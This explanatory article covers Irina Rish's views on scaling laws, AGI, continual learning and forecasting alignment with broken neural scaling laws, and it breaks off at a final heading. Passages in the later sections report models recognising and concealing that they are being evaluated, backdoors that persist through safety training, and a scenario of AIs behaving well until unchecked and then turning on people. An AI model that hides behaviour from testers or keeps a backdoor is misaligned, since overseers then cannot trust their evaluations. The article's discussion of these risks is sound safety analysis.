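# Irina Rish's views on AGI, alignment and AI risk

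## Who Irina Rish is and why she thinks scale leads towards general intelligence

Irina Rish is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems change as their developers make them larger. She is a full professor at the Université de Montréal, where she leads the Autonomous AI Lab, and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, according to her Mila profile, *Irina Rish*. She also holds the Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI, a government research post that runs from 2020 to 2027. Her group, the CERC-AAI Lab, puts the grant at ten million dollars, though Davidson (2021), in *Irina Rish wants to solve one of AI's biggest challenges*, put it at $34 million. Rish studied applied mathematics in Moscow, took a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Irvine, and worked at IBM for two decades, partly on brain imaging, before moving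 to Montreal in 2019. Since October 2021 her lab has organized a workshop series called "Neural Scaling Laws: Towards Maximally Beneficial AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

Rish came to scaling from research that it could make unnecessary. Her lab had spent several years designing special training methods to make neural networks more reliable, and at IBM she had looked to neuroscience for ideas. By her account, a student, Ethan Caballero, introduced scaling to Mila in early 2020. She now thinks that larger models and more data lead towards general intelligence, though since at least 2021 she has also named several things that scale alone may not supply.

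### What she means by AGI

Researchers have never agreed on what AGI means, and Rish tends to point this out before she gives her own definition. In a December 2021 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 123 Irina Rish* (2021), she took the term literally, saying that "general" means versatile and so AGI is AI that can do more or less anything people can do. In *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*, a keynote to a transhumanist conference, Rish (2024) defined AGI more technically as a system that generalizes to tasks far "out of distribution", which means tasks unlike the data it learned from. Such a system should be able, as a person is, to learn chess, then Go, then the violin, and also go out and buy groceries, though it need not beat the human champion at Go.

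Rish also quotes OpenAI's definition on a slide in *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She likes it because it requires the tasks to be useful and the system to work without supervision. A machine that could learn any trade to an ordinary standard would satisfy her technical definition but not OpenAI's, while one trained in every paid occupation might satisfy OpenAI's without having learned anything far from its training data. Her own definition is more relevant to her evidence about scale, which mostly concerns learning and generalization.

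Rish focuses on generalization because, in her account, it has been the goal of learning from data since long before AI. A statistician fits a curve to some points and uses it to predict the next one, assuming that the new point comes from the same source as the old ones. Machine learning researchers try to generalize further from the data, and their models often fail. Her standard example is a network that has learned to recognize cows from photographs taken on grass. It misidentifies a cow on a beach because the background was easier to learn than the cow. She compares such networks to lazy students who study to the test.

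Several branches of the field developed in response to failures of this kind. One, which her lab worked on, uses invariant risk minimization, a method that trains a model on several environments at once and pushes it to rely only on features that predict the answer in all of them. Work on adversarial robustness deals with tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. Continual learning deals with learning new things one after another without losing what came before, and she has called it the most realistic route to a generalist agent.

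Rish offers an analogy for how all this might lead to AGI. Suppose the world, though complicated, has a finite number of basic components, which in practice would be something like elementary procedures. An agent that had learned them all could recombine them to do reasonably well at tasks it had never seen. Rish presents this as only the gist of an idea, and she says openly that it depends on a hope that the number of components is finite.

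### What a power law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size, its data or its computing power. The simplest kind is a power law. For a language model, the quantity to predict is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next piece of text. If N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the law reads

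L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.076 for model size, provided that data and computing power are not in short supply. Make the model ten times larger and the loss gets multiplied by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. That is a cut of 16%. Another factor of ten takes 16% off what is left, so a model a hundred times larger has a loss about 30% lower. Halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

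Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line, so a developer can extend it from small, cheap models to predict the loss of an expensive one that nobody has built yet. But the line is rather flat, which means that loss falls slowly as models grow. This is why Rish, in the Brain Inspired interview, called the slope the field's "billion dollar question". If a change of method doubled α to 0.152, halving the loss would take a model about 96 times larger instead of 9,000 times larger.

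Rish often points out that research on scaling laws predates 2020. In her slides, she traces the power law for data back to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes, Vladimir Vapnik and others, who worked with networks that were tiny by today's standards. Joel Hestness and colleagues confirmed it in 2017 over many orders of magnitude of data, and Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues extended it to model size in 2019. Kaplan's group added computing power as a variable and made the subject famous because their work fed into GPT-3.

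Her own group has studied why larger models do better. The abstract of *Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning*, listed by Mila, describes a point in training at which improvement abruptly slows. The researchers attribute this to the model reaching a state where getting better at predicting one piece of text makes it worse at predicting another. Larger models hit this slowdown at a lower loss and improve faster after it.

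The formula predicts only how well a model guesses text. A reader could accept all of these curves and still doubt that they lead anywhere near AGI, so Rish needs further steps to argue from falling loss to general intelligence.

### The case for scale

Her argument starts with "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in 2019. Sutton held that in 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had beaten everything else by a large margin. Chess programs won through massive search, although many researchers had tried to write down how good players think. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods trained on a lot of data replaced rules and features that experts had spent decades designing. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy clever designs and, Rish adds, reviewers at top conferences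 reward them.

Rish treats this mainly as advice about how to spend a career and her students' time. A typical paper shows that a new method beats older ones on some benchmark at one scale. She would rather see how performance changes across scales, because a method that wins on a small dataset may lose on a large one. She thinks researchers should stop copying evolution's finished products and try to build in the more general constraints that led evolution to them. She does not read Sutton as telling researchers to throw away all human knowledge.

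The next step explains why clever designs lose their advantage. Every design carries assumptions about the problem, which researchers call priors or inductive biases. A convolutional network, for instance, has assumptions about vision built into its structure. A vision transformer has far fewer. Rish's slides show that convolutional networks do better when images are scarce and that transformers overtake them when images are plentiful. She explains this with Bayes' rule, which in logarithmic form says:

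log posterior = log prior + log likelihood of the data + constant

The prior contributes one fixed term, while the likelihood grows with every new example, so with enough data the likelihood outweighs the prior. The better the prior, the less data is needed. But no amount of data can correct a prior that rules out the truth altogether, which is another reason to prefer designs that assume little. Even the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, improves with scale, though less efficiently than a transformer.

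Rish's third piece of evidence is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Like GPT-2, it predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. The two have nearly the same architecture, but GPT-3 is orders of magnitude larger. It could do things that GPT-2 could not, such as pick up a task from a few examples. Within the GPT-3 family, small models failed at arithmetic and larger ones managed it, starting with the easiest sums. These results connect loss to ability. But a skill that appears suddenly does not follow a simple power law, so a straight line can't describe it. Her group's broken neural scaling laws, which join several power laws into one curve, are an attempt to deal with that.

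Finally, scale eased the problems that her lab had been attacking with special methods. In the 2024 keynote, Rish said of out-of-distribution generalization that large models had "kind of solved it". A few minutes later she said, more carefully, that even if the old problems weren't solved, there had been great progress on them.

Some of what looks like better generalization may come from a training set so broad that fewer things fall outside it. A network trained on a few thousand photographs of cows in fields has never seen a cow on a beach, but a model trained on a large part of the internet probably has. That is a real gain, and for many practical purposes its source doesn't matter. But Rish's definition of AGI requires competence at tasks far outside the training data, and better test results that come from broader data are weaker evidence of that competence than they seem.

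### Where she thinks scale may fall short

Rish jokes about the slogan that scale is all anyone needs, but has never said it is true, and she has called the enthusiasm that followed Kaplan's paper a religion. When asked in 2021 to choose between built-in assumptions and scale, she said the field should want both, because the right assumptions might make performance improve faster with scale. She also reported evidence against this hunch. Kaplan had told her workshop that for GPT-3, improvements in architecture seemed to matter less than size.

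Rish's favorite illustration is that whales and elephants may well have more neurons than people do without matching human abilities, so their brains presumably scale less efficiently. This is thin evidence, because three species are too few to establish a scaling curve, and Rish herself allows that a whale's brain may be just right for a whale's life. But the example does show that two systems of similar size can have very different abilities.

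A second worry is that the curves may flatten. During questions after the 2024 keynote, someone asked how society should decide whether to put a trillion dollars into a single model. Rish said that she did not have a good answer. She noted that later research, the so-called Chinchilla scaling laws, had shown that smaller models could match larger ones if they got more data. Then she added that she did not want to sound like a supporter of Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, but that scaling might indeed hit a wall. The wall she had in mind is the irreducible entropy of the data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can guess what the preceding words leave open. With that floor included, the law becomes

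L(N) = E + (N₀ / N)^α

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Take made-up numbers: if E is 1.5 and the rest of the loss is 1.0, a model ten times larger brings the total from 2.5 to 2.34. That is a cut of about 6%, where the simple law promised 16%. Her conclusion was economic. At some point another trillion dollars may not be worth it. Whether useful abilities would level off along with the loss is a different matter, since small gains in prediction can still carry a model past the point where it starts getting sums right.

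Other doubts concern the kind of system a neural network is. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, Rish (2023) observed that even the brain of a larval zebrafish is always active. A transformer, by contrast, does nothing until it receives input. The following year, she described the brain as a dynamical system full of feedback loops, and GPT-like models as enormous statistical models with fixed weights. She suspects that constant internal activity could help a system represent knowledge and act on its own, which also bears on how dangerous the system might be. Software can run a language model in a loop by feeding each output back in as the next input, which is roughly how AI agents work, but Rish is talking about activity that the network itself sustains.

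She also draws on an idea from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who treats feelings as sensors of the body's state that help an animal maintain homeostasis, the internal balance that keeps it alive. On this view, an organism develops intelligence because it would otherwise get hurt or die, and a system that can do neither has no reason to develop it. Rish calls this a hypothesis. As a strict requirement it looks doubtful, since language models have learned so much without a body to look after. She makes the weaker suggestion that such a drive might improve today's large models.

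### Continual learning and her forecasts

The limit she discusses most often is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before. Human memory fades more gradually. Rish told Davidson that the difficulty is a trade-off between stability (retaining what the system knows) and plasticity (adapting quickly).

In the 2021 interview, she described several remedies that researchers have borrowed from the brain. They can slow changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks. They can replay old examples alongside new ones, much as the brain seems to consolidate memories during sleep. Or they can let the network grow, as some brain regions appear to add neurons when an animal's surroundings change a lot. She said she has forgotten many of her undergraduate courses, and would be content with a system that also forgets but can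 relearn old material from a few examples.

In 2021, some of Rish's colleagues thought scale could make continual learning unnecessary, because one huge model trained on enough varied data would already know whatever it needed. Rish agreed for any fixed set of tasks, since a large enough model with rich enough data will eventually cover them all, and forgetting is then no longer a problem. But she thought that if new tasks keep arriving without end, a model of fixed capacity may run out of room, and it would then have to expand and keep learning. Whether it does depends on how fast its capacity grows relative to the complexity of the tasks it still has to face. She called continual learning "the ultimate test for anything that is called AGI".

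This is her most useful contribution to the argument about scale, because she shows where each side is right. It also raises some doubt about her analogy of basic components. If the world has a finite list of them, a large enough model could learn the whole list and stop learning. Sutton now takes the opposite view. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton puts large language models at about a quarter of intelligence, so he does not think his essay "The Bitter Lesson" vindicates relying only on scaling them up.

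Rish has treated the problem as one of cost as well as principle. Her example in 2024 was Gato, a DeepMind model trained on a fixed mix of text, images and games. She asked whether adding another game would mean retraining the whole model from scratch. Her lab's answer is continual pretraining, which means training a good existing model further on new data.

Rish has given few dates for her predictions. In December 2021, the host of Brain Inspired asked her for a timeline. The automatic transcript garbled her one-word reply, but the host took it to mean ten years for lifelong learning, another name for continual learning. She gave no separate figure for AGI and instead discussed whether the two are the same thing. Ten years would end in late 2031. At the halfway point, in late 2026, models are far more capable than when she spoke, which fits her view of what scale can do for tasks that training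 covers. Continual learning has progressed less. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote repeated at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026, noted that researchers often name it as a major missing component of modern AI. The forecast could still come true, but nothing so far suggests that it was too cautious.

Her own emphasis has shifted in the same direction. In *AI & Scale*, a talk at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico, Rish (2025) went from the early scaling laws to inference-time computation, in which a model such as OpenAI's o1 uses extra computing power on a problem before it answers. This gives developers something to scale besides size and data, and it is consistent with Sutton's essay, which named search and learning as the methods that make use of more computation. According to the institute's summary, she also discussed why the field might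 have to move beyond transformers to "truly brain-inspired dynamical systems". She has a commercial interest in part of this because she co-founded a startup that develops more efficient models.

The following year, at the institute's UK meeting, Rish (2026) named the goal in the subtitle of *Beyond Scaling*, "Toward Continual and Adaptive Intelligence". Her lab's current projects match this goal. The CERC in Autonomous AI Lab still studies how the abilities of large models change with scale, and it lists adapting to changing data without forgetting among its recent research.

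## Using scaling laws to forecast alignment

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. Rish thinks researchers can forecast it with the same tools they use to forecast capability. If measurements of small models can predict how well a large one will do arithmetic, similar measurements might predict how helpful or honest it will be. In a December 2023 talk, Rish said she wanted to predict how systems develop "for both capabilities and alignment purposes". She also said that safety and capability research should go on together, because nobody has to choose between them.

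Rish distinguishes two kinds of forecasting by what the forecaster can see. In the "open book" case, researchers watch a training run from the inside and look for patterns that precede a change in behavior. In the "closed box" case, someone else owns the system, so researchers can only extrapolate from its outputs. Her group has worked on both, and its best-known result is a formula for the closed-box case.

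### A formula for curves that bend

Besides skills that appear suddenly, a simple power law can't describe a behavior that improves for a while and then gets worse. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a replacement, which they borrowed from astrophysics. Rish and David Krueger are the other two authors, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) has the form

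y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as model size, data or computing power, and y is the measurement of interest, such as an error rate. The constant a is the level that y approaches but cannot pass, b moves the curve up or down, and c₀ sets the slope of the first segment. The number n counts the breaks, where the curve changes slope. For each break, dᵢ is the location, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ is the sharpness, with smaller values making a sharper turn. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant.

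Each bracket is almost exactly 1 when x is far below dᵢ, so it has almost no effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the bracket becomes (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which changes the exponent of the whole curve.

An invented example is an error rate with one break, where a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.2, c₁ = −0.5, d₁ = 10⁶ and f₁ = 0.1.

| Scale x | Early power law alone | With the break |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.158 | 0.158 |
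| 10⁶ | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| 10⁸ | 0.025 | 0.251 |

The error shrinks as x^(−0.2) until x reaches about a million, then grows as x^(0.3). By x = 10⁸, it is ten times what the early power law predicts. This change is almost undetectable in small models. At x = 500,000, halfway to the break, the curve differs from the early power law by about 0.005%, which no real experiment would detect. A researcher with data only up to that point could not tell this curve from one with no break, or from one with c₁ = +0.5, where the error starts to fall faster. Fitting the curve therefore requires data near the break.

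Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers. They used between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples, but their formula could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720. They then simulated the same curve without noise, to imitate an unlimited number of runs, and still needed data up to 415. They concluded that if a sharp break lies well beyond the largest model anyone has measured, there is currently no way to predict what comes after it. This is a serious limit for safety, because developers would most want to foresee dangerous behavior that first appears at an untested scale.

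In her 2024 keynote, Rish called BNSL "the functional form to rule them all", but she was careful about predicting transitions, which she said works "if stars align", with practically no noise and many data points.

### How well it extrapolates

With enough breaks, BNSL can match any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. The researchers therefore fitted it to the smaller scales and checked its predictions against held-back data from larger ones. They compared it with four older formulas on a public benchmark of scaling data. BNSL had the lowest error on 69% of the image classification tasks (50 of 72), compared with 14% for the next best formula. On language tasks, it had the lowest error on 75% (15 of 20), compared with 10% for each of the next best formulas.

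A formula can have the lowest error of the five and still predict poorly, and BNSL sometimes had a much higher error than another formula. For one model on Caltech101, a set of everyday images, BNSL's logarithmic error was 0.213, while a plain power law's was 0.125. Rish and her co-authors suspect that in such cases the largest point they fitted fell near or before a break. Their longest successful extrapolation used OpenAI's published data on GPT-4 and reached more than 100,000 times the computing power of the largest run in the fit. But it forecast loss, in this case a measure of how well the model predicted computer code, and loss usually changes smoothly.

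They also fitted BNSL to three sets of alignment measurements from research by the AI company Anthropic, and it extrapolated all three accurately. The first was how highly people rated the helpfulness of models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between its answers. The second was the error rate on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The third was calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

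This supports a narrow version of Rish's claim. Helpfulness and calibration are closely related to capability, and none of the three curves measures deception, which the paper names among the behaviors its authors hope to forecast. Such curves also have few models to draw on. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, so the authors fitted the curve to seven and predicted the eighth. A formula with just one break has six constants to estimate, and they found seven points enough for some GPT-3 tasks but too few for many others. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) similarly says that BNSL predicts reasonably well across a wide range of curves, but that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain and a single best-fitting curve hides that uncertainty.

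A tool that forecasts both capabilities and alignment may help capabilities research more, an objection that Caballero and colleagues raised themselves. They answered that older scaling laws were especially poor at predicting safety-relevant measurements, so safety researchers had more to gain from a better formula. They also warned that whoever has the most computing power can collect the most data points and therefore forecast furthest ahead. Both points seem right, and the second is awkward for anyone who hopes that universities or regulators will do the forecasting.

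### Looking inside a training run

The open-book method doesn't require many models of different sizes. Its main example is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get unseen examples right. Someone who stops training too early will conclude that the network has learned nothing general.

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou, Rish and colleagues (2023) looked for an early sign of grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on small mathematical tasks, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 97. In one typical run, the network memorized the half of the examples it was trained on within 300 steps, but took about 7,000 steps to get the other half right.

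The researchers then varied two settings: the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. For each combination they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps, and compared this with accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked alike. Strong early oscillations tended to go with later success, so a researcher could abandon an unpromising run after 4% of its length. Rish compared this to epilepsy, where unusual oscillations in the brain precede a seizure. (She described the oscillations in the loss as high-frequency, while the paper's abstract has them as low-frequency.)

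The sign is not perfectly reliable, since a large learning rate can increase oscillations without leading to grokking. It may also be less useful outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) showed that grokking can occur with other kinds of data, such as images of handwritten digits, but is more dramatic in arithmetic tasks. Rish called the work "purely empirical" and unfinished.

Its connection to alignment is still only an analogy. The oscillations indicate that a network will eventually learn the task it is being trained on. To forecast deception, researchers would need an early sign of deception in particular, which they could find only by comparing training runs that produced deceptive models with runs that didn't.

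### Alignment as inverse scaling

Caballero, the student who brought scaling to Mila, made a broader claim in a 2022 interview on The Inside View podcast, *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, saying that "all alignment is inverse scaling problems". Inverse scaling normally means that a behavior gets worse as models get larger, but when pressed, Caballero said he meant anything that fails to improve steadily, including things that improve for a long time and then deteriorate, as in the invented example above. He suggested that models might become easier to interpret until their concepts exceed human understanding, much as calculus is beyond a dog. Rish has not made this argument herself.

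He concluded from this that a training method might stop some behavior from getting worse in small models, but without a formula that extrapolates well, nobody can say whether the method will still work at a trillion parameters.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the published evidence and finds that whether scale helps or hurts depends on the risk. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user), but their confidence is better calibrated. In one comparison of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, size made no difference to how well they resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). So Caballero's "all" is too strong, at least for the models measured so far.

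Canale's own proposal is to measure effort. For each risk r, the "alignment burden" is the amount of data, computing power or lost capability that it takes to bring the risk below a fixed level in a model of size N:

B_r(N) = a_r · N^(α_r)

If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, alignment takes up a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1. When the exponent is above 1, the share grows until the developer can no longer afford alignment.

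Extrapolating from small models is difficult when several risks add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one risk adds 100·n^0.5 to the total burden and another adds n^1.2, where n is size relative to the smallest model. The total is 101 at n = 1 and about 1,251 at n = 100. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.55, which looks manageable, and predicts a burden of about 192,000 at n = 1,000,000. The true burden is about 15.9 million, some 80 times more, because the second risk now makes up most of the total. Canale proves that fits on small models always underestimate the burden at larger sizes when it is a sum of power laws with different exponents. The proof doesn't cover risks that level off or disappear at scale, which can make small-model fits too pessimistic.

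This is a problem for simple power laws more than for Rish's program, because the total in the example is itself a BNSL with one very gradual break near n = 720. Unlike a sharp break, a gradual one also gives some warning. Between n = 1 and n = 100 the local slope rises from 0.51 to 0.64, which careful measurements could detect. Canale recommends reporting such local slopes next to the overall fit.

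### How many examples, and whose values

Rish has also asked whether larger models need fewer examples to learn how to behave, which she calls the sample complexity of alignment. Her example is MAGMA, an older vision-language model. When her group showed it a picture of an old woman crossing the road and asked whether to help her, it answered no, because she was a burden to society. Rish suggested a little RLHF to "teach it some values", and said that the group's current system no longer gives such answers.

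Canale's pilot study applied the same training method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computing power needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the computing power needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with an exponent of 0.48. Each example takes more computing power to process in a larger model, so both results imply that larger models needed fewer examples. For truthfulness, this was partly because larger models had a better starting point, and the exponents moved towards 1 among the largest models. The estimated exponent for sycophancy, 0.89, was too uncertain to classify.

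The pilot also included a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. General safety training done without knowing the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Training on few examples is therefore most helpful when the trainer already knows what is wrong.

It also assumes that the trainer knows what is right. Rish says that when she teaches alignment, some student always asks whose values the system should follow, and she has no settled answer. She considers it an open question whether people could ever agree on one set of values, or whether ethics can be objective. She has suggested a way of thinking about the problem that draws on her earlier work on invariant risk minimization.

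For the network that relied on grass to recognize cows, the environments would be farms and beaches. The method looks for a representation Φ of the image, and a classifier w that uses it, such that the same w is the best possible one in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimizes Rₑ(·∘Φ) for every environment e

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The condition rules out a representation that keeps the background, because it would need one classifier for farms and another for beaches. A representation can keep the shape because the shape's relation to the label is the same in every environment.

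Rish sees the same search in *On What Matters*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit tried to reconcile three traditions of judging moral principles: by their consequences, by whether everyone could will them to be universal, and by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Parfit argued that the best versions of these traditions converge, like climbers going up the same mountain from different sides. Rish said that from her "nerdy perspective" Parfit was trying to do invariant risk minimization on ethics, and that the problem may not be solvable.

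The analogy helps describe Parfit's aim, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is getting correct labels. Invariant risk minimization needs them in every environment, and while everyone agrees on which photographs show cows, moral theories give conflicting labels. A system that kept only the judgments they share could classify gratuitous cruelty as wrong but would have little basis for judging the cases people argue about. Agreement among three philosophical theories also wouldn't settle whose values count, since most people hold none of them in a pure form.

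### When the measurement itself is in doubt

Even if people agree on values, a forecast can only be as accurate as the measurements it is based on. Caballero said in 2022 that the hard part was finding a test that would expose a model trying to deceive its testers. Researchers have since found that models often recognize when they are being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so the awareness is also becoming harder to detect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-deployment testing that several properties that let people monitor AI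 systems are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behavior, but if it does, a scaling law can predict test results accurately and still mislead. Suppose the true rate of some harmful behavior stays at 10% at every model size, while the share of it that models hide during tests grows from none to 90%. The measured rate falls from 10% to 1%, and BNSL might extrapolate that false improvement very well. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models become more capable. Canale recommends varying whether the model has reason to think it is being tested and reporting how the results differ. Researchers could then at least plot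 test awareness against scale, though if a model almost always suspected a test, they would have few cases without that suspicion to compare against.

This is the most serious objection to Rish's program. Researchers can obtain data near a break, though it is expensive, but more data of the same kind does not correct a biased measurement. The open-book approach may have an advantage here because training dynamics may be harder for a model to disguise than its answers, but nobody has yet shown that those dynamics reveal deception.

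A forecaster could fall back on perplexity, which simple scaling laws predict well because it is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e^L

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model chooses among. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, and a loss of 2.34 to about 10.

But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without improving those predictions, and an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same perplexity. A safety forecast has to predict what models can do and are inclined to do, which is much harder than predicting perplexity.

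## Living with AI, catastrophic risk and the pace of development

In her forecasts, Rish treats an AI system as something to measure from the outside. When she discusses the longer term, she tends to imagine people and AI developing together, which influences her view of the risks. She thinks careless development could end badly, but that stopping development could be just as dangerous.

### A hybrid of person and machine

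In December 2022, Rish went on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk to discuss transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. According to the program's summary of the episode, *Prof. IRINA RISH* (2022), she suggested that people see AI as a tool to augment human abilities instead of something to control and regulate. By the same account, she argued that a hybrid of human and AI intelligence is a better goal than an AI smarter than people, and that it could benefit both sides. Her example was technology that tracks a person's mental states and helps them understand themselves.

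The episode's references include "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if they rely on it as others rely on their brains. By that standard, anyone who relies heavily on an AI assistant is already partly a human-AI hybrid.

The idea of a human-AI hybrid is hard to reconcile with Rish's definition of AGI, which requires a system to work without supervision and therefore without needing a human half. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years, teams of people and programs could beat the best programs playing alone, but the programs eventually became so strong that their human partners had little to add. Hybrids may therefore be a temporary stage, unless people decide to stay in it.

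Wanting AI to augment people doesn't imply wanting it soon, either. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, also thinks technology should augment human intelligence, not replace it, but she concludes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Can AI Help Build Smarter Humans* that the field should move away from the race to AGI.

### Alignment as raising a child

In a 2022 interview, Rish compared aligning an AI to raising a child. She used similar terms in her 2024 keynote, when she asked whether larger models need fewer reminders about "how to behave properly".

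Parenting is an appealing model for alignment because it works well enough most of the time, even though parents can't write down a rule for every situation or look inside a child's head. They set an example, correct mistakes and gradually extend their trust. Belshaw, in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who considers love and caring for children important parts of human intelligence and applies them to alignment. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further, judging by the chapter title "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting" in his debate with Shapira, *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*.

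But the parenting analogy assumes that correcting behavior will also change values. A boy who stops hitting his sister may have come to care about her, or he may have learned to hit her only when nobody is looking. Most children do come to care, partly because they start out wanting approval and feeling distress when others are upset. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Steven Byrnes describes a route to what he calls "social-instinct AGI", which starts with reverse-engineering some of the innate drives that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply in people. If he is right, good parenting depends on drives that nobody has yet built into an AI.

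A language model learns a great deal about human values from text, but *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* distinguishes learning those values from adopting them as goals. A con artist, for example, can understand other people's values without sharing them. Rish has considered giving AI systems one innate drive, to keep themselves in balance, which is closer to a baby's hunger than to its affection for its parents.

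AI systems also differ from children in their reach, since a badly trained model may talk to millions of people, while a badly raised child is one person whom others can usually restrain. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that a developer has to produce a single set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints. A change meant to improve safety can have unexpected effects on all the others.

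In other ways, developers have it easier than parents. They can retrain a model with one part of its training changed, test thousands of copies, and adjust the network directly. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has argued that even if developers could only use prompts, they would still have an advantage over people trying to influence other people, because they can run controlled experiments.

### AI Optimism

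Belrose and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, started the AI Optimism community in 2023. By Rish's account, calls to stop AI development were gaining support and might have influenced governments, so several people in the field set up a Discord server and a website in response. Rish said she was involved, but that Belrose and Pope were the most active members. She encouraged her audience to read their blog.

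In Rish's summary of the community's principles, people should be able to use AI and contribute to it without being prevented by "overly strict regulations", and progress should not stop, especially at this stage. Belrose has said that "optimism" here means these kinds of values together with a factual belief that alignment is easy.

Belrose and Pope defended that belief in an essay called "AI is easy to control", where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Rish gave no probability of catastrophe in her 2023 or 2024 talk, and recommending the blog doesn't mean she agrees with every estimate in it.

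Their main argument is that neural networks are "white boxes". A developer can read every weight in a network, and training adjusts all of them at once:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the training loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. If a hidden motive makes a model do worse in training, this rule weakens the motive, whereas a person can keep a secret desire for years.

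Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a "huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. He thought researchers could probably work it out eventually but were making slow progress.

The formula itself also has a gap. If a motive never affects what a model does in training, it doesn't change the loss, so the gradient gives no signal to remove it. An optimist can answer that an idle motive takes up capacity that could be used for something else, so training would tend to remove it. Experiments have to settle how strong that pressure is, and it is discouraging that general safety training usually failed to remove a backdoor in Canale's pilot study.

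Critics also doubt that evidence from today's models carries over to much more capable ones. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* agreed that people might get a lot of useful and safe work out of current kinds of AI. But the participant also raised a scenario in which systems smarter than people behave well until they are doing tasks that people can hardly check, and then turn on them. The participant thought that ruling this out with 99% confidence would take a concrete plan for getting from one stage to the next.

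The optimists have some support inside the big laboratories. Shah told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will end up with catastrophically bad goals by default. His claim is weaker than the optimists', since an outcome can be far from the default and still have a probability well above 1%.

### Caution without fear

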